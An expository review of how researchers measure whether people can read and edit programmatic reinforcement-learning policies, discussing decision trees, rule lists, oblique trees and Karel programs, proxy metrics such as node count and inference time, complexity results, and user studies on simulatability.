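# Measuring whether people can read and edit policy programs

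## What is a policy program, and what would show that a person can read it?

A policy program is a written set of instructions that tells an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing system, what to do in every situation it can meet. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action* and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning means searching for a policy that yields as much reward as possible over time.

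Usually that policy is a neural network, and the rule exists only as numerical weights (thousands of them even in a small network). A policy program spells the rule out as a decision tree, a list of rules or a piece of code. Advocates of policy programs argue that software can check them and that people can read them. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified game of Pong, once they had lengthened the paddle slightly to remove a flaw that the checker found. A proof like this settles the first claim, but the second can only be confirmed by testing it with people.

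### Four forms of policy program

The standard toy problem is cart-pole. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and at every step the policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the pole's rotation speed, called "spin" below. In the version that *MoËT* (2019) describes, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 steps. Positive numbers mean "to the right".

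A *decision tree policy* reaches an action through a sequence of yes/no tests, each of which compares one feature of the state with a cutoff. Here is a small one, with invented cutoffs:

```
if spin < 0:
    if angle < 0.05: push left
    else:            push right
else:
    if angle < -0.05: push left
    else:             push right
```

Suppose the pole leans slightly right (angle 0.03) and is rotating left (spin −0.5). The first test and the one beneath it both succeed, so the policy pushes left.

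A *rule list* is a single chain of conditions, and the first one that holds decides the action. Another invented example, for the same cart:

```
if spin < -0.4:      push left
else if spin > 0.4:  push right
else if angle < 0:   push left
else:                push right
```

The third line applies only when the conditions in the first two are false, that is, when the pole is rotating slowly. A reader has to remember this because it isn't written in the third line itself.

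An *oblique tree* compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) quote a hand-written solution to cart-pole with only one such test, which pushes right if 3 × angle + spin is greater than zero and left otherwise. In the state above, the sum is 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.41, so this policy also pushes left. It needs one test where the ordinary tree needs three, but the reader must multiply and add. Ding and colleagues consider the smaller structure potentially more interpretable. The common belief is that ordinary trees are easier to interpret, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) cite user studies that support it in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*.

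The last form is code with loops. Karel is a small teaching language for a robot that walks on a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. An invented Karel program, for a corridor with at most one marker in each cell:

```
while front_is_clear:
    if marker_present: pick_marker
    move
turn_left
```

Here the robot's action depends on both what it senses and which line the program has reached. After the final turn, the robot stays put even if the way ahead is clear again, because the program has ended.

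### Where the programs come from

Researchers mostly obtain these programs from algorithms, which take two main approaches. One is to search in a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language whose grammar defines the permitted commands, the permitted conditions and the ways to combine them. In *Can You Improve My Code?*, Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues use a bottom-up search. The algorithm generates every program of size one, then combines these into larger and larger programs, running each as it goes. If two programs give the same outputs on a set of sample inputs, it keeps only one. Because the search goes from small to large, the first program that solves the task is also the smallest that does.

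Exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible as the language grows. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) therefore add a *sketch*, a restricted grammar that fixes the general shape of the program. They also train a neural network on the task and search for the program whose actions best match the network's. Without the sketch, they found no program within twelve hours of searching that could finish a lap of a simulated car race.

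The other route is *distillation*, in which a simple policy learns to copy a network. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, first records what the network does in each state as it plays. It fits a decision tree to those records, lets the tree play, adds what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action has serious consequences. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree. Bastani and colleagues call the resulting trees, which have under 1,000 nodes, "relatively small". That is a fair description for a verification program, but probably not for a human reader.

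A distilled tree may not reveal much about the network it was distilled from. Ding and colleagues trained several trees of a related type on the same data and got noticeably different structures. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use no teacher network and instead optimize the tree directly for the reward it earns.

No human reader takes part in any of this. The algorithms maximize reward or agreement with a network, and they account for readability by limiting program size or by breaking ties in favor of simpler programs. For instance, when two programs' lap times were within a second of each other, Verma and colleagues preferred the one with fewer "if" statements.

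### The claim that people can read them

Verma and colleagues stated the claim in a form that much later work adopted. They wrote that the language and the sketch "characterize what we consider 'interpretable'". On this view, any program that the language and the sketch permit is interpretable, and nobody has to try reading it. They added that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and in place of an experiment they printed the program that controls acceleration in the car race.

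That program receives 29 sensor histories and uses two, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. A formula moves the engine speed towards 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and towards 0.40 otherwise. The formula is a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that adds three terms: the current gap from the target (here times 3.97), the sum of recent gaps (times 0.01) and the latest change (times 48.79). A control engineer would probably see all this in under a minute. Someone unfamiliar with PID controllers sees two long lines of arithmetic and has to compare them symbol by symbol to find that only the target differs. Even the engineer could not compute the output from the program alone, because the sum covers only the last five readings, a limit stated in the paper's text but not in the code.

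Their cart-pole program is much shorter. It adds up the recent readings of sensor 0, subtracts the latest reading of sensor 3, and returns action 0 if the result is positive and action 1 if not. A reader can't understand it without knowing that, in the simulator, sensor 0 is the cart's position and sensor 3 is the pole's spin. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that any assessment of a program's readability depends on what the reader already knows.

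Later papers have mostly supported the claim in the same way, with a printed example and a commentary. Vos and Verwer print a cart-pole tree with four paths and explain it in words. If the pole leans and turns to the same side, the tree pushes towards that side; if it leans one way and turns the other, the tree keeps pushing towards the side on which it leans. Taken literally, this amounts to "always push towards the lean", for which one test would do. A tree with four paths has three tests. Whatever the other two contribute must lie in the exact cutoffs, and the commentary leaves those out. The invented tree above shows how much that can matter: with the pole leaning slightly right and rotating left, "push towards the lean" gives right and the tree gives left. So even a careful explanation by the people who built a four-path tree would not let a listener predict it everywhere. (Of their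 larger tree, with 29 nodes, Vos and Verwer themselves say that it may be too large to interpret completely.)

Other papers infer readability from the form of the program. Abdollahi and colleagues built a system that rewrites game-playing programs written by people. They reason that the people who wrote the programs "are likely to understand" the changes because much of the original structure survives. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models for ordinary prediction tasks, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them readable. Kohler and colleagues complain that some work claims interpretability without trying to evaluate it. An early exception is *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which timed 15 people as they traced the decisions of cart-pole policies.

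### What "readable" could mean

Verma and colleagues could have based a better test on *simulatability*, which Lipton (2016) proposed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper they cite. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude.

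Lipton then splits the notion in two: the effort of computing a single output and the size of the whole model. These differ widely for trees. A full binary tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 tests, but reaching any one action takes only 10. A person checking why the robot just turned left reads those 10, but may have to read most of the 1,023 to check that it never turns left near a staircase. The two measures don't diverge for a weighted sum, because every action uses every weight. With loops, computing an output can take more steps than the program has lines. The Karel program has four lines, but following it down a corridor of ten cells takes nineteen tests and nine moves. Lipton concludes that no model class is inherently readable, and that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact network.

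He also names a separate property, *decomposability*, which requires each part of a model, including its inputs, to have an intuitive meaning. The cart-pole program is easy to simulate but does badly on decomposability because its sensors are identified by number.

Neither definition comes with a measurement procedure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that there is no fixed protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey used the number of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study used the distance between people's estimates and the true value. Two studies that report "simulatability" may therefore have measured different things.

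Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify the possible tests by who takes part and what they do. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with a model's help. For a policy program, safety engineers might audit a controller before release. A *human-grounded* evaluation simplifies the task so that students or paid online workers can do it. A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy, such as the number of nodes in a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that proxies suit model classes that somebody has already validated, for example in experiments on people. Without such an experiment, a node count measures the size of a tree but doesn't show whether a person can read it.

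### What a study can ask of a reader

"Reading" a policy covers at least five abilities, and the Karel program is long enough to show that they differ.

- Predicting one action. The participant sees the program and a state, say a marker underfoot and a clear path ahead, and names the next action. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this *forward simulation*. Answers are right or wrong, and the experimenter can time them.
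- Describing the overall behaviour. Many readers would probably say that the robot walks to the wall and collects every marker on the way. It doesn't. The loop ends as soon as the robot reaches the last cell, before the marker test runs there, so a marker against the wall stays where it is.
- Finding a fault. Someone who wanted a clean corridor has to notice that leftover marker in the code, preferably without a hint that anything is wrong.
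- Making an intended edit. A second marker test after the loop repairs the program. Swapping the two lines inside the loop looks just as good, and leaves the first marker behind instead of the last.
- Working beside the agent. A person who shares the job must anticipate the robot while both are moving, and the measure is how well the pair does. A program that takes five minutes to decipher may be no help here, however clear it is in the end.

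Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. A participant could predict single actions without error and never notice the marker by the wall, because questions about a single step don't require looking at where the loop stops.

Many studies also ask people how readable they find a program. These ratings measure *perceived interpretability*, which can be high whether or not the reader has understood the program. A reader who believes that the robot collects every marker may give the Karel code the top rating, and so may a reader who has spotted the fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim class a related task, choosing the better of two explanations, as a "basic face-validity test", which shows that an explanation looks right to people. Ratings are still useful because engineers are unlikely to adopt a format they dislike. But they can substitute for measures of performance only if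 the two rise and fall together, and in experiments with tree policies they diverged.

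## What do program size, depth and node count measure?

Ratings and prediction tests both need participants, who cost time and money. Many papers on policy programs therefore report proxies instead.

In a decision tree, each test and each final action is a *node*, and the final actions are *leaves*. *Depth* is the number of tests on the longest path from the top of the tree to a leaf, and *average path length* is the mean number of tests needed to reach an action. Researchers can measure the size of any program in lines of code or bytes. They can also measure *inference time*, which is how long a computer takes to run the program and choose one action, and *verification time*, which is how long a solver takes to prove that the policy never does some particular thing.

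These numbers disagree even on the three small cart-pole policies of the previous section. (A rule list is also a tree, one in which every test has a leaf on at least one side, so the same counts apply to it.)

| Cart-pole policy | Leaves | Nodes | Depth | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Rule list | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Oblique tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The ordinary tree and the rule list have the same number of nodes, but the tree is simpler by depth and the list is simpler by number of lines. The oblique tree is smallest by all three measures because none of them includes its arithmetic.

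### Counting nodes, tests and lines

A tree with a single leaf has no tests. Each split replaces a leaf with a test and two new leaves, so the tree gains one test and one leaf. A binary tree with K leaves therefore has K − 1 tests and 2K − 1 nodes, and a paper that reports the number of leaves adds no information by also reporting the number of nodes.

Trees with the same number of nodes can differ in depth, the number of tests on the longest path. A tree with d levels of tests has at most 2^d leaves, so a tree with K leaves has a depth of at least log₂ K, rounded up. The depth is greatest, at K − 1, when every test has a leaf on at least one side. For example, a tree with 64 leaves has 127 nodes whatever its shape, but its longest path can have anywhere from 6 to 63 tests.

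Average path length depends on what one averages over. In the balanced 64-leaf tree, every path has 6 tests. In the chain-shaped tree, the mean over leaves is about 32.5. But if half of the remaining states reach a leaf at each test, the mean over states is just under 2, so the chain takes fewer tests on average than the balanced tree, even though its longest path has 63. Which average applies depends on the states the agent meets while acting.

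In Lipton's terms, depth and path length are proxies for the effort of working out one action, and node count is a proxy for the size of the whole model. Kohler and colleagues (2025) criticize Bastani and colleagues, among others, for using node count alone as a general measure of interpretability.

It isn't always clear what a paper counts as a node. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) sets its node limit at twice the number of leaves, so a 64-node tree has 31 tests. But the trees in its timing experiment have 64 "test nodes", about twice as many tests.

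Program size, depth and node count also don't reflect what each test computes. One program in that 2024 paper exactly reproduces a human expert's fertilizer schedule for maize, which applies three different amounts at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program has only five tests, but one checks whether a quantity of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and another subtracts the biomass from the nitrogen. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible features, but a farmer would probably still prefer the original schedule.

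The number of lines of code also depends on layout. The ordinary cart-pole tree takes six lines if each action shares a line with its condition and ten if each action has its own line. One line can also contain a whole PID formula, as in the car-racing program of Verma and colleagues.

### Timing a computer in place of a reader

Node counts don't work for comparing a tree with a neural network, because a network has weights instead of tests. For their 2025 paper, Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that apply to any policy, so they used inference time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action and size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

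They took trained networks from a public collection and distilled them into 15 kinds of simpler policy: a linear policy (one weighted sum for each action), ordinary and oblique trees in five sizes each, and small neural networks in four sizes. The tasks were eight classic control problems such as cart-pole, four simulated robots and four Atari games. Repeated runs with different imitation methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 policies. About 35,000 of these were for classic control and only 400 were for Atari.

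Timing these policies in their original software would have measured the software more than the policies. In the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues, trees with 64 oblique tests took 236 microseconds per action in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, and 79 microseconds as plain Python programs. The neural networks, which ran in a third piece of software, took 466 microseconds. The choice of software alone can therefore change a tree's "readability", as measured by run time, by a factor of three.

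The remedy in the 2025 paper is *unfolding*. Kohler and colleagues translate every policy into plain Python that does one operation after another, with no library calls and no operations on whole arrays. Their printed example is a linear policy for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The state is the car's position and velocity. The unfolded program computes one score for each of three actions and takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the scores are:

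```
action 0, push left:    0.969 × (−0.5) − 30.830 × 0.01 + 0.575 = −0.218
action 1, no push:     −0.205 × (−0.5) + 22.592 × 0.01 − 0.630 = −0.302
action 2, push right:  −0.763 × (−0.5) +  8.237 × 0.01 + 0.054 =  0.518
```

The policy takes action 2 and pushes right. To find this out, a reader has to do six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. Every other state requires the same number of operations.

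Inference time is meant to capture that effort. A reader who wants to know what the policy does in general needs some algebra instead. Subtracting the first score from the third shows that, at position −0.5, pushing right scores higher than pushing left unless the car is already moving left faster than about 0.009. Roughly, the policy pushes the car the way it is already going, which is how one gets a swing moving. Someone who has seen this can predict most actions near that position without arithmetic, but the program's inference time and size have not changed.

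Kohler and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes and recorded its average time per action and its size. On the classic control tasks, trees were faster than networks, as one would expect, since a tree uses only one of its branches at a time. But networks could be smaller in bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. No class of policy was best on both measures. The class that offered the best compromise between reward and simplicity also varied by task. It was a network in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and a tree in Pong.

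They also checked which features of a task best predict how its policies score. The number of values in the state accounted for about 81% of the total importance for inference time and about 36% for size. Inference time therefore largely reflects how many numbers the task gives the policy.

### Is a slow program hard to read?

Kohler and colleagues report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. They collected no new data from people, but compared their results with two conclusions from older literature, that people find trees easier to understand than models built on equations and that how interpretable people find a tree varies with its size.

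Some of the works they cite for this don't look like user studies. Freitas's 2014 article on comprehensible models is subtitled "a position paper", and Lavrač's 1999 article, which they cite for the claim about size, is titled "Selected techniques for data mining in medicine" and sounds like a survey of methods. Either article may well describe other people's experiments, but agreement with a position paper supports a proxy much less than agreement with measurements of readers would.

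The argument is also partly circular. Without unfolding, policies of the same class but very different sizes got almost the same score, and Kohler and colleagues reject those scores because they contradict the belief that size matters. They used that belief to choose the procedure, so the procedure's agreement with it isn't independent evidence. Their two measures also rank trees and networks differently, since the trees are faster but the networks are smaller. They take the first result to agree with the user studies and the second to agree with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree, so it's hard to see which result would have counted against the method.

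A direct test would time people as they work out actions from the unfolded programs and check whether the programs that are slow for a computer are also slow for people.

Inference time probably understates how much harder arithmetic is for people than a simple comparison. Python takes roughly as long to compare two numbers as to multiply them. A person can see at a glance that 0.03 is less than 0.05, but may need paper to calculate 0.763 × 0.482. Making a program easier to read can also increase its size in bytes. In the MountainCar program, for example, replacing `s[0]` and `s[1]` with "position" and "velocity" would add at least 24 bytes.

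Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that loops are a further difficulty. If the number of repetitions depends on the state, the unfolded program changes length from one step to the next. Unfolding the Karel program from the previous section would mean writing out every test on the way down the corridor, but a reader who understands "while" only has to read its four lines.

### The cost of answering questions about a policy

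Verification time measures how quickly an engineer can check a policy with a solver, without reading the program. Bastani and colleagues used fast verification as an argument for trees. Kohler and colleagues object that trees and networks need different solvers, so comparing their verification times is partly a comparison of the solvers.

They therefore timed verification for networks only, using 500 random questions per task. Each question asked whether any state in a given region leads to an action in a given range. For LunarLander, a useful question would be whether the policy ever pushes the craft towards the ground when it is already close to it. They kept only the times for questions where the solver proved that no such state exists, which is the answer a safety engineer hopes for. Verification time grew roughly exponentially with the other two measures. This shows only that three measurements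 made on computers are correlated, although Kohler and colleagues regard it as further validation.

Complexity theory offers a comparison that doesn't depend on any particular solver. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how the computation needed to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size. They considered three types of model, all with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output: decision trees (strictly, a slightly wider family of diagrams), neural networks, and single weighted sums with a threshold, which is what an oblique tree with one test computes.

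Imagine a robot with many yes/no sensors that has just stopped. An engineer might ask how few readings would have to change for it to keep going. She might also ask for a *sufficient reason*, a set of readings that guarantees the stop whatever the other sensors show. She could check a set that she already has in mind, or look for the smallest one. Finally, she could fix some readings and count the combinations of the others that make the robot stop. The results were:

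| Question | Tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the output | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the combinations | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems with no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

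The fast entries use simple methods. To find the smallest change in a tree, an algorithm works up from the leaves and records at each node the fewest readings that must change to reach the opposite output from there. In a weighted sum, each reading contributes a fixed amount, so the algorithm ranks the contributions and starts with the largest. The same ranking finds the smallest sufficient reason. A tree has no such ranking, because a reading's importance depends on the branch.

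So trees are never harder than networks in this analysis, but neither trees nor weighted sums are easier than the other on every question. Kohler and colleagues (2024) cite the result as showing that trees can answer such questions in polynomial time and networks can't. That overstates what trees can do when the question is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

In a finer analysis, Barceló and colleagues also showed that the smallest-change question is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under standard assumptions and a limit on the precision of the weights. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) again finds that questions about how much of an input could change while the output stays the same are easier to answer for trees and weighted sums than for networks with several layers.

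Barceló and colleagues point out that their results concern the worst case, and they don't claim to have measured human understanding. A complexity class describes how the required computation grows across a whole family of models, so it can't be used to rank two particular programs. For example, a tree with 1,023 tests gets the same entries in the table as a tree with three.

### Tests that make no difference

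Sufficient reasons also show how much of a path through a tree actually matters. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if it tests features that the output doesn't depend on, given the other conditions on the path. One of their examples is a tree that answers yes or no about a tic-tac-toe board. It comes from an algorithm designed to produce trees that are both accurate and small. Written as code, it looks like this:

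```
if x in centre:            yes
else if x in top_left:
    if x in bottom_left:     yes
    else if x in top_right:  yes
    else:                    no
else if x in bottom_right:
    if x in bottom_left:     yes
    else if x in top_right:  yes
    else:                    no
else:                      no
```

The tree has 8 leaves, 15 nodes and a depth of 5. Suppose x holds the bottom-right and top-right corners but none of the other three squares. The tree then makes five tests before it answers yes. Three of those tests make no difference, because when x holds both corners the answer is yes whatever the other squares contain.

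The whole tree is equivalent to one rule: the answer is yes if x holds the centre, or at least one end of each diagonal. An ordinary tree cannot use "or" inside a test, so it has to repeat the bottom-left and top-right tests in two branches. A program in a language with "or" could mention each square once. Node count therefore depends on the notation as well as on the program's behaviour.

To find the features that matter, Izza and colleagues start with all the features on a path and remove them one at a time. If removing a feature makes a different output possible, they put it back. The remaining features guarantee the output, and none can be removed without losing that guarantee. A smaller set may exist, but the method can be fast because it doesn't have to find the smallest one, which Barceló and colleagues showed is hard.

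Better learning algorithms can't remove all the redundancy. Suppose a robot must stop if any of its m sensors detects an obstacle. Whatever order a decision tree tests the sensors in, one path must test m − 1 sensors that detect nothing before it reaches the last one. If the last sensor detects an obstacle, that reading alone is a sufficient reason to stop, but the path contains m tests.

Redundancy is also common in practice. Across 67 public datasets, Izza and colleagues found that on average 32.1% of the paths were redundant in trees from one learning tool and 46.9% in trees from another. In published examples of "optimal sparse" trees, the share was between 55% and 75%. Smaller trees don't necessarily have less redundancy. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports a 55-node tree in which 85% of the paths were redundant and a 111-node tree, built by the same tool for a different dataset,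 in which 8% were.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable. How much this matters depends on the reader's task. Someone who predicts an action by following the tree has to make every test on the path, so depth is still the right count for them. Someone who wants to know why the tree gave its answer may wrongly believe that the centre square mattered. Software can remove the redundancy quickly, in at most 0.4 seconds per tree for trees from the first tool.

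The trees in these experiments are classifiers, so the percentages may differ for policies, but the same effect occurs in the small cart-pole policy tree. When the pole leans well to the left, at an angle of −0.2, the tree pushes left whichever way the pole is rotating. A reader who follows the tree still has to check the direction of rotation first.

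## Do smaller trees and rule sets help people predict a model's output?

Most controlled experiments on this question use *classifiers*, models that sort an input into a category such as "reptile" or "bad credit risk". A classifier tree looks like a policy tree with categories at its leaves instead of actions. The experiments measure up to three things: how often people answer correctly, how long they take, and how difficult they find the model. People usually took longer with bigger models and rated them as more difficult, but their accuracy rarely fell measurably.

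### Time depends mostly on the path

For *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues gave 69 people a survey about trees that sort animals into seven classes by features such as feathers and number of legs. Most participants were students or data-mining researchers, and 52 of the 69 answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. In the easiest task, people classified an animal. In the others, they worked out which features would have to change to put the animal in a different class, checked a statement about amphibians against the tree, or looked for an exception such as a flightless bird.

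Piltaver and colleagues varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each test, and the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the question. They then compared questions that differed in only one of these. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the rated difficulty in 16 of 18. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and only on questions that weren't trivial. The two effects were closer in size when people had to check statements or find exceptions, which required looking at more of the tree.

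(In the task about changing an animal's class, people had to make one mouse click for each level of the tree. Some of the extra time there was therefore spent clicking.)

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested a measure that applies to other models as well as trees. They counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on a given input, and predicted that people would be slower and less accurate when the count was higher. This count is closely related to inference time, which Kohler and colleagues use as a proxy for how interpretable a policy is, so the experiment comes close to testing that proxy on people.

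The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes or no) and a small neural network. The analysis covers the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried. People took longer when there were more operations, most clearly when they ran a model from scratch. Some needed more than half an hour for a single neural network.

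For a tree, however, the operation count depends only on the path's depth. Each test takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the node is a leaf and making the comparison. The final leaf adds two more, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations. This matches Slack and colleagues' example, in which a path of 5 tests takes 17 operations and a path of 10 takes 32. Their result for trees therefore supports the finding about depth, but it doesn't show that operations predict reading time better than depth does.

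The number of operations could add information in comparisons of different kinds of model. But every network in the experiment needed more operations than any of the regressions, so it's hard to tell whether people were slower on networks because of the extra operations or something else about networks.

### New concepts cost more time than new rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied *decision sets*, which are collections of rules that each apply independently, unlike a rule list, where the order matters. Participants read that a machine learning system had learned which meals or medicines suited some aliens. For example, a rule might state that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it's calm, or when it's grumpy and the weather is rainy. The study used aliens to stop people from relying on what they already knew about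 food or medicine.

Each question asked people to recommend something that would satisfy the alien, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 online workers for six experiments, but kept 367 after removing those who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes on one question.

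Each experiment varied one kind of complexity. The number of rules went from 2 to 10, for instance, and the number of newly defined concepts from 1 to 5. A concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules use, as when "picnic mood" stands for "sunny and calm". Lage and colleagues estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Meals |
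|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

The two effects that involve concepts were statistically significant in both the meal and medicine experiments, while the effect of repetition was not significant in either. The published p-values for rules and terms fall below the corrected threshold only in the medicine experiment. The paper attributes this result to the meal experiment, apparently by mistake.

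One new concept added about as much time as five or six new rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that algorithms should prioritize limiting new concepts and overall length over limiting repetition. The study's design explains part of that ranking. According to their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people had to use every concept in the set to reach the answer, but the facts about the alien still appeared only three times each when the number of rules went up. An additional concept therefore added a step to the reasoning, while an additional rule mostly added a line to skim. Similarly, Piltaver and colleagues found that the path a person had to follow through a tree mattered more than the branches around it.

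Naming a concept once, instead of spelling it out in every rule, slowed people down by 8 to 13 seconds. Lage and colleagues had expected it to save time, much as programmers expect a well-named helper function to make code easier to read. They suggest that separate definitions make the set harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. Each named concept also appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it removed little repetition. The result might well reverse for a familiar concept that a program uses twenty times.

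### Accuracy is harder to move

Lage and colleagues found that none of the kinds of complexity they varied had a significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that complexity does no harm, because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think any difficulty therefore led to slower answers rather than more errors. They had also excluded more than half of the recruits, presumably including many of those who would have made the most errors.

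Piltaver and colleagues had a similar problem, because 97.6% of answers in their classification task were correct and the few errors looked like random slips. This left little room for tree size to affect accuracy. Accuracy fell with tree depth in the other tasks, but not significantly.

The type of question had a much larger effect. Only 72.8% of answers were correct when people had to find an exception in the tree. Data-mining experts got 89% right on that task and students 64%, although the two groups had done equally well at checking statements. In Lage and colleagues' experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for questions about a changed fact as for simple predictions. A researcher who tests only the simplest task could easily overestimate how readable a model is for the purpose that matters.

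Slack and colleagues found larger differences between models. After running each model on one input, participants saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new output without a fresh worksheet. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

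Random guessing would give about 50% on each question and 25% on both. On the changed input, the results for neural networks did not differ significantly from guessing.

Slack and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy falls as the number of operations rises. Their detailed results show this trend clearly for trees, which had the widest range of operation counts, but not within regressions or within networks. They suggest that the ranges there were too narrow, or that some people hadn't understood those tasks. They also tentatively propose a limit of about 100 operations, because participants consistently failed on the largest networks. But no participant saw a tree or regression of that size, so the limit might apply only to networks.

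The results for logistic regression suggest that people may struggle with oblique trees, which also use weighted sums. More than a third of the answers were wrong, even with a worksheet that set out every multiplication. But the worksheet may have caused some of the errors. In its last step, people had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result was greater than 0.5, when they could have just checked whether the total was positive. A reader of an oblique tree would not face this step.

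The form of a model's rules can also affect how accurately people understand them when the number of rules barely changes. Lage and colleagues chose decision sets partly because an earlier experiment had found that people describe a model's categories faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list. In that experiment, 47 students on a data-mining course read either a set of 12 rules or a list of 11, learned from the same medical records, then wrote descriptions of the patients whom the model would diagnose with a particular disease. The descriptions were correct 81% of the time with the decision set and 17% with the list. Scores on true-or-false questions were 97% and 82%, respectively.

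The list was probably smaller than the set, which had about 38 conditions in total. The published average for the list counts the conditions of all earlier rules again at each rule. If each condition is counted once, the list had only 15 or 16, assuming its rules were about equally long. But the list was shorter partly because the exclusions that earlier rules impose on later ones were not written out, and the students often forgot these exclusions in their descriptions.

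The gap might be smaller for predicting a single output, because the reader of a list can work down from the top and stop at the first rule that fits. The students had to state everything that leads to one category, which is harder and more like listing every situation in which a robot would turn left.

### What people prefer

Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to rate how comprehensible 11 whole trees were, without a specific question to answer. Here the best predictor was the number of leaves, whose correlation with the average difficulty rating was 0.97. The correlations were 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches at each test. (Leaves and nodes can give different results here because some of the trees weren't binary and had three or four branches at a test.)

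Path depth was the better predictor when people used a tree to answer one question, and leaf count was better when they judged the tree as a whole. These results fit Lipton's distinction between single outputs and whole models. They also mean that researchers need to decide what people will do with a policy before choosing a proxy.

The best proxy may also depend on the data. Slack and colleagues cite experiments in which an algorithm used people's responses to choose among decision trees. It favoured different measures, such as node count or average path length, on different datasets. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes a way to avoid choosing a single measure. The researchers trained people to use decision trees to spot suspected cancer cases, and found that comprehension varied with the tree's characteristics. They fitted a model to predict how well people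 would understand a tree, and used it to pick the best one. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, people understood the trees picked this way significantly better and classified cases more accurately.

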